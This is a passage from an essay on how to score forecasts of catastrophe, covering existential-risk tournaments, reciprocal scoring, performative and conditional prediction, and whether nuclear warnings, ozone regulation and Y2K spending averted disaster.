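The rule for the engineer and the dam becomes simpler if a precaution costs C and prevents the whole loss L. Taking it is worthwhile when C is less than p × L, or

p > C / L

Meteorologists use the cost-loss rule for decisions such as whether to protect a crop from frost. If the precaution costs a hundredth of the loss, people should take it whenever the probability of the loss is above 1%. When the danger is only just above that level, about ninety-nine alarms in a hundred will be false, and the policy will still save more than it costs. The proportion of false alarms mostly reflects how little the precaution cost compared with the disaster. If officials waited for a 20% danger, they would raise fewer false alarms, but the policy would be worse.

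An incompetent forecaster can use the same defense. Someone who issues warnings at random will also be wrong nearly every time, and telling him apart from a good forecaster takes many cases. If the danger was really 1% on each occasion, there is a 37% chance that no catastrophe would follow any of a hundred warnings, and a 5% chance that none would follow any of three hundred.

Underestimating the risk of a catastrophe can do more harm than exaggerating it, so some researchers want the score to penalize underestimates more heavily. Karger and colleagues oppose this. They think forecasters should report what they believe, and policymakers should account for the stakes in their decisions. They would rather educate officials who ignore any risk below 1% than inflate the forecasts. This seems right for a track record too, since readers can't tell how far to discount exaggerated numbers.

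### Forecasts on which nobody can collect

A forecast that everyone will die is especially hard to reward. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) approvingly quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic claims cannot be tested by experiment, "at least not more than once".

In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) compares the problem to asking an employee whether her firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm will pay her at the end of the quarter, and only if it survives, she does best to say there is no risk. The rule that grades only quiet decades creates the same incentive. Experts on global catastrophe also face it, because a prize would be worth nothing to them after one.

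Researchers ran into this difficulty in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

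Waiting until 2100 will do little to settle who was right. The median forecasts of extinction through nuclear war were 0.55% and, among superforecasters, 0.074%. If nuclear war hasn't wiped out humanity by 2100, the evidence will favor the superforecasters by only 1.005 to 1. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander made the same point about the AI forecasts and said the participants were all smart enough to see it.

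The organizers therefore offered most of the prize money instead for arguments that persuaded other participants and for forecasts of smaller events on the way to disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds that the accuracy prizes covered questions about 2024 and 2030 and were payable after those dates. The organizers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts.

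In the basic version, organizers randomly divide good forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. They can then pay people within days for a forecast about 2100. The idea is that if the members of the other team are trying to find the truth, and a forecaster can't collude with them, her best guess about their median is her own best guess about the truth. Forecasters would also earn money by all saying 50%, so the organizers have to make it difficult to coordinate.

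Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, using questions whose answers could be checked. Those paid for predicting other forecasters were about as accurate as those paid under a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group. But as Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting a separate panel of superforecasters, who were graded on real outcomes. The participants had good reason to think the panel knew more than they did. The experiment did not show that two groups with equal knowledge would reach the truth by predicting each other.

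Reciprocal scoring with medians may also discourage experts from using private knowledge. Lehmann describes a game with a similar incentive, in which players earn money when their labels for a picture match. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. In October 1962, someone who knew that a Soviet submarine near Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo would have raised her own estimate of the danger. But the other team wouldn't have known about the torpedo, so under reciprocal scoring she would have earned more by forecasting as if she didn't know either.

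Other substitutes have had mixed results. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) graded more than a thousand forecasters on over a hundred political questions without using the answers, and the grades came close to the forecasters' actual Brier scores. Those questions had answers within months, though, and nobody can check whether the method works as well for extinction. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, players paid by a related method soon learned to coordinate on false reports that earned them more, and they told the truth less often than players paid a flat fee. After reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend them yet.

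In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. That is some evidence for the lower figures if skill at predicting people's forecasts is a sign of good judgment about disasters. But these participants may have just been closer to the average opinion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument, with prizes for persuasion, moved neither side much.

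The first real results arrived in 2025, when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group, taken as individuals, beat the simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe.

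One of the 38 shows that a judge can learn much more when something unlikely does happen. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and the specialists 8.6%, so this single event favored the specialists by almost 4 to 1. Eight decades without nuclear war favor a forecast of 1% per decade over one of 10% by only about 2 to 1.

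### Whether such numbers mean anything

People disagree about how much to rely on the tournament's figures. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats them as the best available estimates of the danger from engineered diseases. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on such numbers, though they don't object to researchers producing them.

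They were writing about extinction through AI, but much of their argument applies to other catastrophes. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases, as car insurers do, or by deriving it from a theory, as astronomers more or less can for asteroids. Without either, they think, she is putting a number on a feeling, and people will trust that number more than they should. A survey of the public connected with the tournament supports them, because estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages.

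The risk of nuclear war is easier to estimate than they think the risk from AI is, because there have been crises and false alarms to count. But counting doesn't guarantee that estimates will agree. Beard and colleagues mention two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic, which differed by a factor of more than ten million even though both used the same simple model.

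Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whether she exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who reports the true probability of every event and another who does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the first would score better on the logarithmic rule. It would take about a trillion on the Brier score.

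These enormous figures depend on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough on the logarithmic rule. If the questions were all about rare events, about a thousand would be enough. If one forecaster always said 1% and the other always said one in a million, three hundred independent cases in which nothing happened would favor the second by about 20 to 1. Scoring rules can therefore catch this kind of exaggeration in principle, but nobody has anywhere near three hundred independent cases for nuclear war.

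They also worry that, because the logarithmic score can give a forecast of zero an infinite penalty, an unsure forecaster will choose a figure near the top of her range. But as they say in a footnote, her best report is the average of the range. If she finds 1% and 0.01% equally plausible, she should say about 0.5%. That looks high next to 0.01%, but it is what she believes overall, so the score hasn't led her to exaggerate.

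Their doubt about reciprocal scoring is harder to answer. Now that the tournament's medians are public, participants in a future tournament can start from them because they expect everyone else to do the same. The forecasts would then converge even if nobody had learned anything new.

### The predictions that can be marked now

The early warners also made predictions about matters other than war, and some of these have clear answers.

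| Prediction | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues, 1945: others would need three or four years to make up the American head start | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 | Right |
| The same: eight or ten years to draw even | The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953 but matched American numbers only in the late 1970s | Wrong on numbers |
| The same: an arms race was certain without international control | There was no such control, and the world had about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s | Right |
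| Russell, November 1945: an atomic bomb might set off a far more violent explosion in hydrogen | The United States did this in 1952 | Right |
| Snow, 1960: China and several more states would have bombs within six years | China did, and no other new state | Half right |
| Kennedy, 1960: ten, fifteen or twenty countries with a nuclear capacity by 1964 | Five had the bomb | Wrong |
| Kennedy, 1963: perhaps 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | About seven | Wrong, unless his condition excuses it |

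Predicting the length of the American nuclear monopoly was harder than it now looks. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested a bomb the next month. The CIA had in effect given the correct date a probability of zero, for which the logarithmic penalty is infinite. The seven scientists in Chicago had made a much better forecast four years earlier, with less information about Soviet progress.

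Their forecast of an arms race was also correct, and because they called it "certain", its penalty is zero under either rule. It was an easier prediction because the Soviet Union had started a bomb project during the war and had spies at Los Alamos, so the race had begun on one side before the committee met.

Kennedy's forecasts show how much a score can depend on wording. In 1960 he spoke of a "nuclear capacity", and an admirer could say that he meant the ability to build a bomb, which more countries had than built one. At a press conference in March 1963 he said he saw the possibility of a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. The Brier penalty for that forecast is 0.09 if a judge reads "possibility" as 30%, and 0.49 if he reads it as 70%. A moment earlier, Kennedy had said he feared such a spread "unless we are successful" in the test-ban talks, which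 produced the test ban that August. Most countries later signed a treaty against the spread of the bomb. Whether he was wrong therefore depends on whether those treaties kept the number down.

Most of the misses concern the number of nuclear states, as Mueller would expect. But the record is much too short to show how skillful the warners were, since Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about a hundred questions to separate good forecasters from lucky ones. Even a longer list of this kind might not show whether they were right about war. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on the short-term questions were as worried about catastrophe as the rest.

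## How to score a forecast that changes its own outcome

The Brier and logarithmic scores reward honesty only if publishing the forecast has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes a 1956 paper that stated this assumption explicitly. Anyone who warns the public about a war hopes the warning will make the war less likely, which would violate the assumption.

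Suppose the chance of war in the next ten years is 30% if nobody heeds a warning and 5% if governments heed it. An expert knows both figures but has to publish one number. If she publishes 30%, governments act, the risk drops to 5%, and her forecast is 25 points too high. If she publishes 5%, nobody acts, the risk stays at 30%, and her forecast is 25 points too low. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.11 for saying 30% and 0.27 for saying 5%. The higher forecast scores better, even though both are off by 25 points, because the outcome is easier to predict when the risk is 5% than when it is 30%.

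A judge can't check whether a 30% forecast of war was right for a world in which nobody listened to the warning, because that world never happened. After ten years of peace, he has a forecast of 30% and no war, and he would have the same evidence if the danger had been 5% all along and the warning had made no difference.

### Allowing for the reaction

If the expert lowers her number before publishing because she expects governments to act, they may not act, and then the lower number will be wrong too. Some economists once thought this problem made correct public forecasts impossible.

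The reaction curve plots each possible published forecast on the horizontal axis against the resulting risk of war on the vertical axis. A forecast is self-consistent where the curve meets the diagonal, because the forecast and the risk are equal there.

Suppose governments do more to reduce the risk when the expert's forecast is higher. The risk is 30% if she says zero, and it falls in a straight line to 5% if she says 50% or more. Only a forecast of 20% matches the risk that results, because governments then do just enough to bring the risk down to 20%.

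In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani proved that such a forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous and the quantities involved are bounded. Herbert Simon published a similar proof for election forecasts in the same year. For a single probability, the curve can't be below the diagonal at the left edge of the graph, because no risk is less than zero, and it can't be above the diagonal at the right edge, because no risk is greater than one. An unbroken curve must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere.

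The theorem does not guarantee that a forecaster will find the right number by correcting herself step by step. Grunberg and Modigliani complained of this misunderstanding in *Reflexive Prediction*. Such correction does work in the example. She starts at 30%, sees that the risk would be 15%, tries that, gets 22.5%, then 18.75%, and closes in on 20%. But suppose governments ignore any forecast up to 10%, which leaves the risk at 30%, and respond fully to any forecast of 20% or more, which cuts it to 5%. Between those forecasts, the risk falls in a straight line. Her corrections then alternate between 30% and 5% forever, although a forecast of about 15.7% would have been right.

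If the curve has a jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose governments ignore any forecast below 15% and act fully on any forecast of 15% or more. If she says 14%, the risk is 30%, and if she says 15%, the risk is 5%. The curve drops from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example, in which officials impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above one half.

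Governments sometimes react in jumps, since they either sign a treaty or don't. But a forecaster seldom knows exactly where the threshold is. If she averages over its possible locations, the curve becomes smooth again from her point of view, and some forecast will match her beliefs.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a correct forecast could exist without anybody discovering it, because the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* objects that Simon's proof depends more on his assumptions about people than on mathematics.

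That objection seems fair for nuclear warnings. Nobody has measured how Russell's broadcasts affected the risk of war, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The same gap exists for prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public forecast. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) calls the size of the prices' effect on events an open empirical question.

### Stable forecasts and good outcomes

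Computer scientists now study this problem under the name performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term in *Performative Prediction* (2020) for predictions that influence what they predict. In their example, a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers in the field look for ways to build models that do well in the conditions the models themselves create.

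Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable forecasts from optimal ones. A forecast is stable if no other number would have scored better in the world that results from publishing it. It is optimal if no other number would have scored better in the world that would have resulted from publishing that number instead. The table shows the difference for the example in which governments respond by degrees.

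| Published forecast | Resulting risk of war | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.5% | 0.25 |
| 20% (stable) | 20% | 0.16 |
| 27.5% (optimal) | 16.25% | 0.15 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.18 |

An expert who cares only about her score will say 27.5%, although she expects the risk to be about 16% once she has said it. Her exaggeration also makes war less likely, but this improves her score only because lowering a risk that is already below one half makes the outcome more predictable.

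A forecast can be "stable" or "optimal" even if the outcome is bad. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect others to, so a higher forecast makes a run more likely. In the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier penalty, 0.09, but the bank will probably survive if the newspaper publishes 10% and fail if it publishes 90%.

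A published forecast of war could work the same way if it frightens two rival governments into arming. A judge who saw a 90% forecast followed by a war could not then tell whether the forecaster could have published 10% just as honestly.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can be well calibrated even when the reaction to her forecasts has jumps, if she picks some of her numbers at random. (She is calibrated if the events she calls 15% likely happen about 15% of the time.) Suppose governments act only on forecasts of 15% or more, and the risk of war is 5% if they act and 30% if they don't. She could randomly choose 40% of cases in which to say 14.9%, and say 15% in the rest. War would then follow in 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15% of cases. A judge who rounds to the nearest percent would find her perfectly calibrated, although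 the risk was never 15% in any single case.

Perdomo considers such forecasts often undesirable, because they can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the differences between cases. They would also be impossible to check for nuclear war, because calibration can only be measured over many cases.

### Profiting from a predictable disaster

A forecaster who can influence an outcome can improve her score by making it easier to predict. In the bank example, an honest forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09. If she instead announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run is 94.6% under the formula used by Oesterheld and colleagues, and the bank is almost sure to fail. Her expected penalty falls to 0.054, the lowest available.

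They proved that for every strictly proper rule, not just the Brier score, there are reactions under which the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent, even when exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. If the reaction curve is smooth and drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) reaches a similar result in a simpler model, where honest reporting can be optimal only if the true probability is exactly one half. Fining forecasters who get caught misreporting doesn't change this.

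For forecasts with only two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found a family of scoring rules that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as desired. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously. A forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy about a probability near two thirds, and a few cents near one half. They also proved that no rule can achieve this closeness to honesty with three or more outcomes, such as peace, a limited nuclear exchange and a general war.

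### Scoring only the branch that happens

The obvious remedy is to treat the "unless" in a warning as a condition and have the expert publish two probabilities, such as 30% if governments ignore the danger and 5% if they act. The judge waits to see what governments do, then scores only the probability for that case.

Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast of this kind exists however governments react, provided that the warning affects the risk of war only through the condition. That requirement is hard to meet. Suppose the condition is a ban on nuclear tests. The warning might frighten governments into putting better locks on their bombs while they go on testing, and it would then change the risk of war even without a test ban. The condition has to cover every important way people might respond, and "unless the nations change course" does so only because it is too vague to score.

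Cancelling a conditional forecast also leaves its probability untested. If governments heed the warning, an expert who said that ignoring it would mean a 30% chance of war gets the same score as one who said 99%. Someone who expects governments to listen can therefore exaggerate the danger of inaction without risking his reputation for accuracy.

Worse, the forecaster can steer the decision with his forecast for the option not chosen, which is never scored. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, in which a decision-maker wants an event that has a 50% chance under one option and a 25% chance under the other. Suppose the event is an arms agreement, and the options are to offer talks or to make threats. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the government offers talks, and his expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If he instead gives talks a 20% chance, the government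 makes threats. His 25% forecast for threats is correct, his expected penalty is only 0.19, and his false forecast for talks is never tested.

A forecaster who can influence policy improves his expected score by lowering the risk of war when it is below 50% and by raising it when it is above. If the available policies carry risks of 5% and 30%, he scores better under the safer policy and has no reason to steer the government away from it. But if they carry risks of 60% and 90%, his expected penalty is 0.24 under the safer policy and only 0.09 under the one that makes war nearly certain.

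Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule for conditional forecasts prevents this kind of manipulation under every possible reaction.

### Other remedies and their costs

A government could instead pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for it. If it values peace at 1 and war at 0 and pays her that amount, she does best by guiding it to the safer policy. But she would earn just as much by saying 40% and 2% as by saying 30% and 5%, because the government would make the same choice. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse policy attractive to her. The two policies here differ by 0.25 in expected value, so the bonus must be smaller than that. To set the bonus, the government must know roughly how much the choice matters, which is part of what it wanted the expert to find out.

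A track record built on this rule would also measure whether the warners' advice helped, not whether the odds they gave were right.

Decision-makers can also keep forecasters honest by sometimes ignoring them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reports a result by Chen and colleagues that forecasters will give accurate conditional forecasts if every option has some chance of being chosen at random. The judge gives extra weight to the rarely chosen options, so that lying about them severely lowers a forecaster's score. A government that ignored the warning in our example one time in a hundred would raise the risk of war from 5% to 5.25%, and no sane government would do that to improve its scoring. *Joint Scoring Rules* itself proposes having forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable if the others benefit equally, but this method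 needs several well-informed forecasters who don't collude.

Boeken and colleagues also suggest removing the event's unpredictability from the score. The expected Brier penalty is the forecaster's error, (q − p)², plus p(1 − p), which depends only on the event. If a judge could estimate the error separately and score only that, forecasters would gain nothing by steering toward a more predictable event. Their method for estimating the error requires at least two outcomes under the same policy, which may be feasible for traffic or loans but not for the Cold War, which happened only once.

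The simplest remedy is to seal the forecast so that decision-makers can't see it. Ordinary scoring then works, but nobody can use the forecast to prevent the catastrophe. Researchers have proposed something similar for AI systems that only answer questions, which would make predictions about hypothetical worlds that their answers can't influence. Less drastically, some Covid forecasters predicted only a short time ahead, before new health measures could have much effect. Among forecasts of nuclear war, the New Hampshire students' answers in the 1980s were close to sealed, since it is hard to imagine a government acting on them. But sealing one warning does not undo the effect of the others, and governments would still have heard from Russell if Snow had kept his speech private.

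### Marking Snow's forecast

Snow's 1960 speech is the early warning best suited to conditional scoring, because it contains a condition, two deadlines and something close to a probability. He expected that, without an agreement on tests, China and several other states would have bombs within six years and some of those bombs would go off within ten.

The lack of a test agreement is clearly a condition. The spread of the bomb is harder to classify. It looks like part of the prediction because Snow gave it a deadline. But he based the prediction on a general rule that if enough states make enough bombs, some will blow up, which makes the spread a condition for the explosions. A judge has to decide whether the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was the agreement Snow meant, and whether the slow spread of the bomb excuses the absence of explosions.

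There are good arguments on both sides about whether the treaty counts as the agreement Snow asked for. It allowed underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after it than before. France and China did not sign, and Snow had worried about the bombs of new nuclear states. But he asked for an agreement on tests "just as a token", and told Americans that they would not get the "99.9 percent 'security'" they wanted. The treaty was at least a token, so it seems fairer to count it.

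In that case Snow's forecast of disaster stopped applying in August 1963, and the judge should score what he said about the course that was taken. He said only that it carried "a finite risk". He gave no number, and he seems to have been thinking of risks to American security rather than of explosions, so the judge has nothing to score.

The judge could still score the forecast on the two years and eight months or so before the treaty, but that period provides very little evidence. If "certainty" means a 95% chance within ten years, spread evenly, the risk was about 26% a year, and there was a 45% chance of no explosion before the treaty. Snow would also have expected most of the danger later, because it was supposed to come from bombs that the new states had not yet built.

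If the treaty doesn't count, the condition was met and Snow is accountable for the rest of his forecast. His defenders could say that the bombs didn't go off only because so few countries built them. But he had predicted the spread just as confidently, so this defense explains one failed prediction by pointing to another. It does keep his general rule from being refuted, because nobody found out what would have happened with a dozen nuclear states.

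| Part of Snow's forecast | If the treaty counts | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| China has bombs within six years | Void | Right |
| Several other states have them too | Void | Wrong |
| Some of those bombs go off within ten years | Void | Wrong |
| Some bombs blow up if enough states make enough of them | Too vague to mark | Too vague to mark |

Under the left-hand column, neither his failed forecasts nor his successful one counts, so an admirer who uses the treaty to excuse the explosions that did not happen also has to give up the credit for the forecast about China.

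Snow gave no date for his general rule and didn't specify how many bombs or states are enough. No warhead has yet caused an accidental nuclear explosion. In 1966 the conventional explosives in two American hydrogen bombs went off when the bombs fell near the Spanish village of Palomares, scattering plutonium, but Snow plainly meant something worse. This long record makes his rule look less certain, though someone who believes it can always say that nine states are too few.

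Whichever column is right, what happened was a mixture of Snow's two branches, and he had made no forecast for a mixture. A forecaster who wants each branch scored separately has to allow for a mixture.

If we treat the forecast as void, the outcome can't show whether Snow was overconfident, because governments partly abandoned the course on which he called disaster certain. A judge can only look at similar warnings whose conditions were met. The clearest of these is the CIA director's forecast about China, which has fared badly so far. One case is limited evidence, but it gives no reason to think that Snow's certainty would have done better.

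## Whether the warnings can be credited with preventing war

Someone who no longer defends Snow's forecast can still argue that speeches like his helped keep the peace. Supporting that causal claim requires an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings. It also requires a way to divide the credit, because other factors may have been enough to prevent war on their own.

### Helping without making a difference

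In a hypothetical crisis, fear of retaliation holds the leaders back nine times in ten. The warnings have also created a revulsion against nuclear weapons, and this holds them back half the time, independently of the fear. If both fail, there is a war.

| Fear of retaliation | Revulsion | Probability | Outcome | Outcome without the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 45% | Peace | Peace |
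| Works | Fails | 45% | Peace | Peace |
| Fails | Works | 5% | Peace | War |
| Fails | Fails | 5% | War | War |

The warnings cut the risk of war from 10% to 5%, which is a large reduction. But suppose the crisis passes, and historians establish that fear of retaliation was enough to stop both sides. Then the warnings lowered the risk without changing the outcome, as a seat belt does on a journey without a crash.

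If historians can't find out whether the fear was enough, the chance that the warnings made the difference is 5% out of the 95% that ended peacefully, or one in nineteen. In general, provided that the warnings never cause a war themselves,

chance that the warnings made the difference = 1 − (chance of peace without them ÷ chance of peace with them)

Even if the warnings only slightly reduce the risk of war in each crisis, the effect adds up over many crises. Over ten such crises, the chance of at least one war would be 65% without the warnings and 40% with them. If all ten passed peacefully, there would be a 42% chance that the warnings had prevented at least one war.

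The case in which both restraints work raises another problem. Fear would have kept the peace without the warnings, and revulsion would have kept it without the fear. If a cause is something without which the outcome would have been different, neither caused the peace. The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Courts have generally held a person who carelessly started one fire liable, even though the other would have destroyed the house anyway.

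Economists sometimes divide credit among causes with a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. They add the causes one at a time and average each one's contribution over every possible order. In the example, revulsion raises the chance of peace from zero to 50% if it is added first, and from 90% to 95% if it is added after fear. Its share is the average of the two gains, 27.5 percentage points, and fear's share is the other 67.5.

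An admirer of Russell could therefore give the warnings 27.5 points and a critic could give them 5, even if they agreed on the facts. The lower figure seems more useful here because both superpowers would have had the bomb even without the warnings.

### The ozone layer and the year 2000

In two other cases it is possible to say something fairly definite about what would have happened if nobody had acted.

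Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a world in which governments ignored the warning that Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published in 1974. They assumed CFC production grew by 3% a year and ran a computer model of the atmosphere's chemistry, radiation and winds into the 2060s. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Severe losses over the poles, which are now seasonal, lasted all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing within five years. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in northern midlatitude summers.

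Actual ozone loss has been a few percent, so the 1987 Montreal Protocol deserves a great deal of credit. Richard Stolarski, who co-wrote the study, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty to work so well. The study's estimate of losses without the treaty depends on only one guess about human behavior, that CFC production would have grown 3% a year. If shoppers had given up spray cans on their own, the losses would have come later.

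However, the simulation removes the regulations entirely, and Molina and Rowland can be credited with only part of the 67%. In 1985 British scientists measuring ozone over Antarctica found the hole there, and governments might have acted on that discovery even if nobody had predicted it. They would have started later and understood the cause less well. The two chemists probably brought the treaty forward by some years, which is still a large contribution.

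The year-2000 computer problem offers a different kind of evidence. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. John Koskinen, who ran the American government's response, said shortly after the date passed that experts had convinced him two years earlier that the world as people knew it would end if nobody did anything more about the problem. This forecast was conditional, and some countries accidentally tested it by doing very little.

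*Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) puts American spending on the Y2K bug at about $100 billion. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* puts British spending at £20 billion. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) describes what happened elsewhere. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and months before the deadline its head thought that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe almost ignored it. A British task force advised travelers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. By the time midnight approached New York, Europe's computers were clearly working. An Australian government report later noted that a Slovenian magazine had been published with the wrong date.

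John Quiggin, an Australian economist, concluded that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted, and that outside a few critical systems people could have repaired faults as they appeared. He was not relying on hindsight, since the skeptics, as he recalls in *Y2K*, predicted during 1999 that even countries that had done almost nothing would come to no harm.

The Senate committee judged the spending necessary but admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that outsiders had known little about how much other countries depended on computers or how ready they were. It also suggested that late starters had done a lot in the last two months by using what others had learned, that multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare, and that contingency plans such as running things by hand had worked better than expected. Barton reported in the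 *New Zealand Herald* that a market research company said the world had overspent by $70 billion. The chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission replied that the company's comparison relied on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology.

Quiggin accepts this point for very poor countries but finds it absurd for Italy, and adds that places with older machines should have had more trouble. A better explanation is that countries that started late caught up by copying the others, but if they could do that cheaply, waiting was a reasonable policy. The committee's figures also support his view. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested 0.001%, so the earlier estimate was at least 2,000 times too high, and people could have known this before the date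 arrived.

Some of the Y2K repair work was clearly useful. Even after the repairs, the date change delayed Medicare payments and degraded an American spy satellite system, and more would presumably have gone wrong without them. The people who raised the alarm were right about the bug and probably prevented a good deal of nuisance, but the evidence that they prevented a catastrophe is poor.

Quiggin also noticed that officials ran little risk by demanding computer repairs. They could say they had warned everyone if computers failed, or that the program had worked if nothing happened. Anyone who advised waiting would have taken the blame for any failure. Slate reported that no government or academic body had examined afterward whether the money was well spent. Generals, diplomats and protesters can all claim credit for the peace since 1945 in the same way. Historians have no second Cold War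 for comparison, so they have to rely on what officials said while making decisions.

### Why nobody used the bomb again

Some of the most useful testimony comes from John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, who wanted to use nuclear weapons more freely. In February 1953 he told the National Security Council that the moral distinction between atomic and other bombs was false and that the government should break it down. In October he said that they must somehow "remove the taboo". Schelling used these remarks in his Nobel lecture as evidence that the restraint was real, since Dulles had no reason to complain about a taboo that didn't exist. Eisenhower approved a policy that treated nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions, and in March 1955 he said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them against military targets as one would use a bullet. Schelling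 took both statements as attempts to talk the taboo away, which failed. By September 1964 President Johnson was saying that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and was treating the "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used one against another as a reason to continue not using them.

It is harder to say where the taboo came from. Dulles complained about it before the Bikini fallout and the Manifesto, so only the first wave of warnings can have helped to create the taboo he saw. The destruction of Hiroshima might have created it even without Russell's warnings. Schelling did not recall anyone worrying, early in the Korean War, that using the bomb would break a tradition of not using it.

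Schelling described one case in which public alarm reached a president quickly. After China entered the Korean War, Truman told reporters that use of the bomb was under consideration. Members of the British Parliament were horrified, and within days the prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to beg Truman not to use it in Korea. The visit took place in December 1950, although Schelling put it before the landing at Inchon that September. But Truman also had military reasons for restraint, such as a shortage of good targets and the need to keep bombs for a war in Europe, so he might well have made the same decision without Attlee's visit.

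In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald made the fullest case for the influence of moral horror. She compared American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. The United States held back in the last three even though the enemy had no nuclear weapons, so she thought fear of retaliation could not fully explain its restraint. In Korea, officials mostly worried about the political damage that other people's horror could do. By the time of Vietnam, several officials shared that horror, and in 1991 they hardly considered nuclear weapons at all. Tannenwald traced the taboo partly to disarmament campaigners, but also to non-nuclear governments at the United Nations and to Soviet propagandists, who wanted to discredit a weapon in which the United States was ahead.

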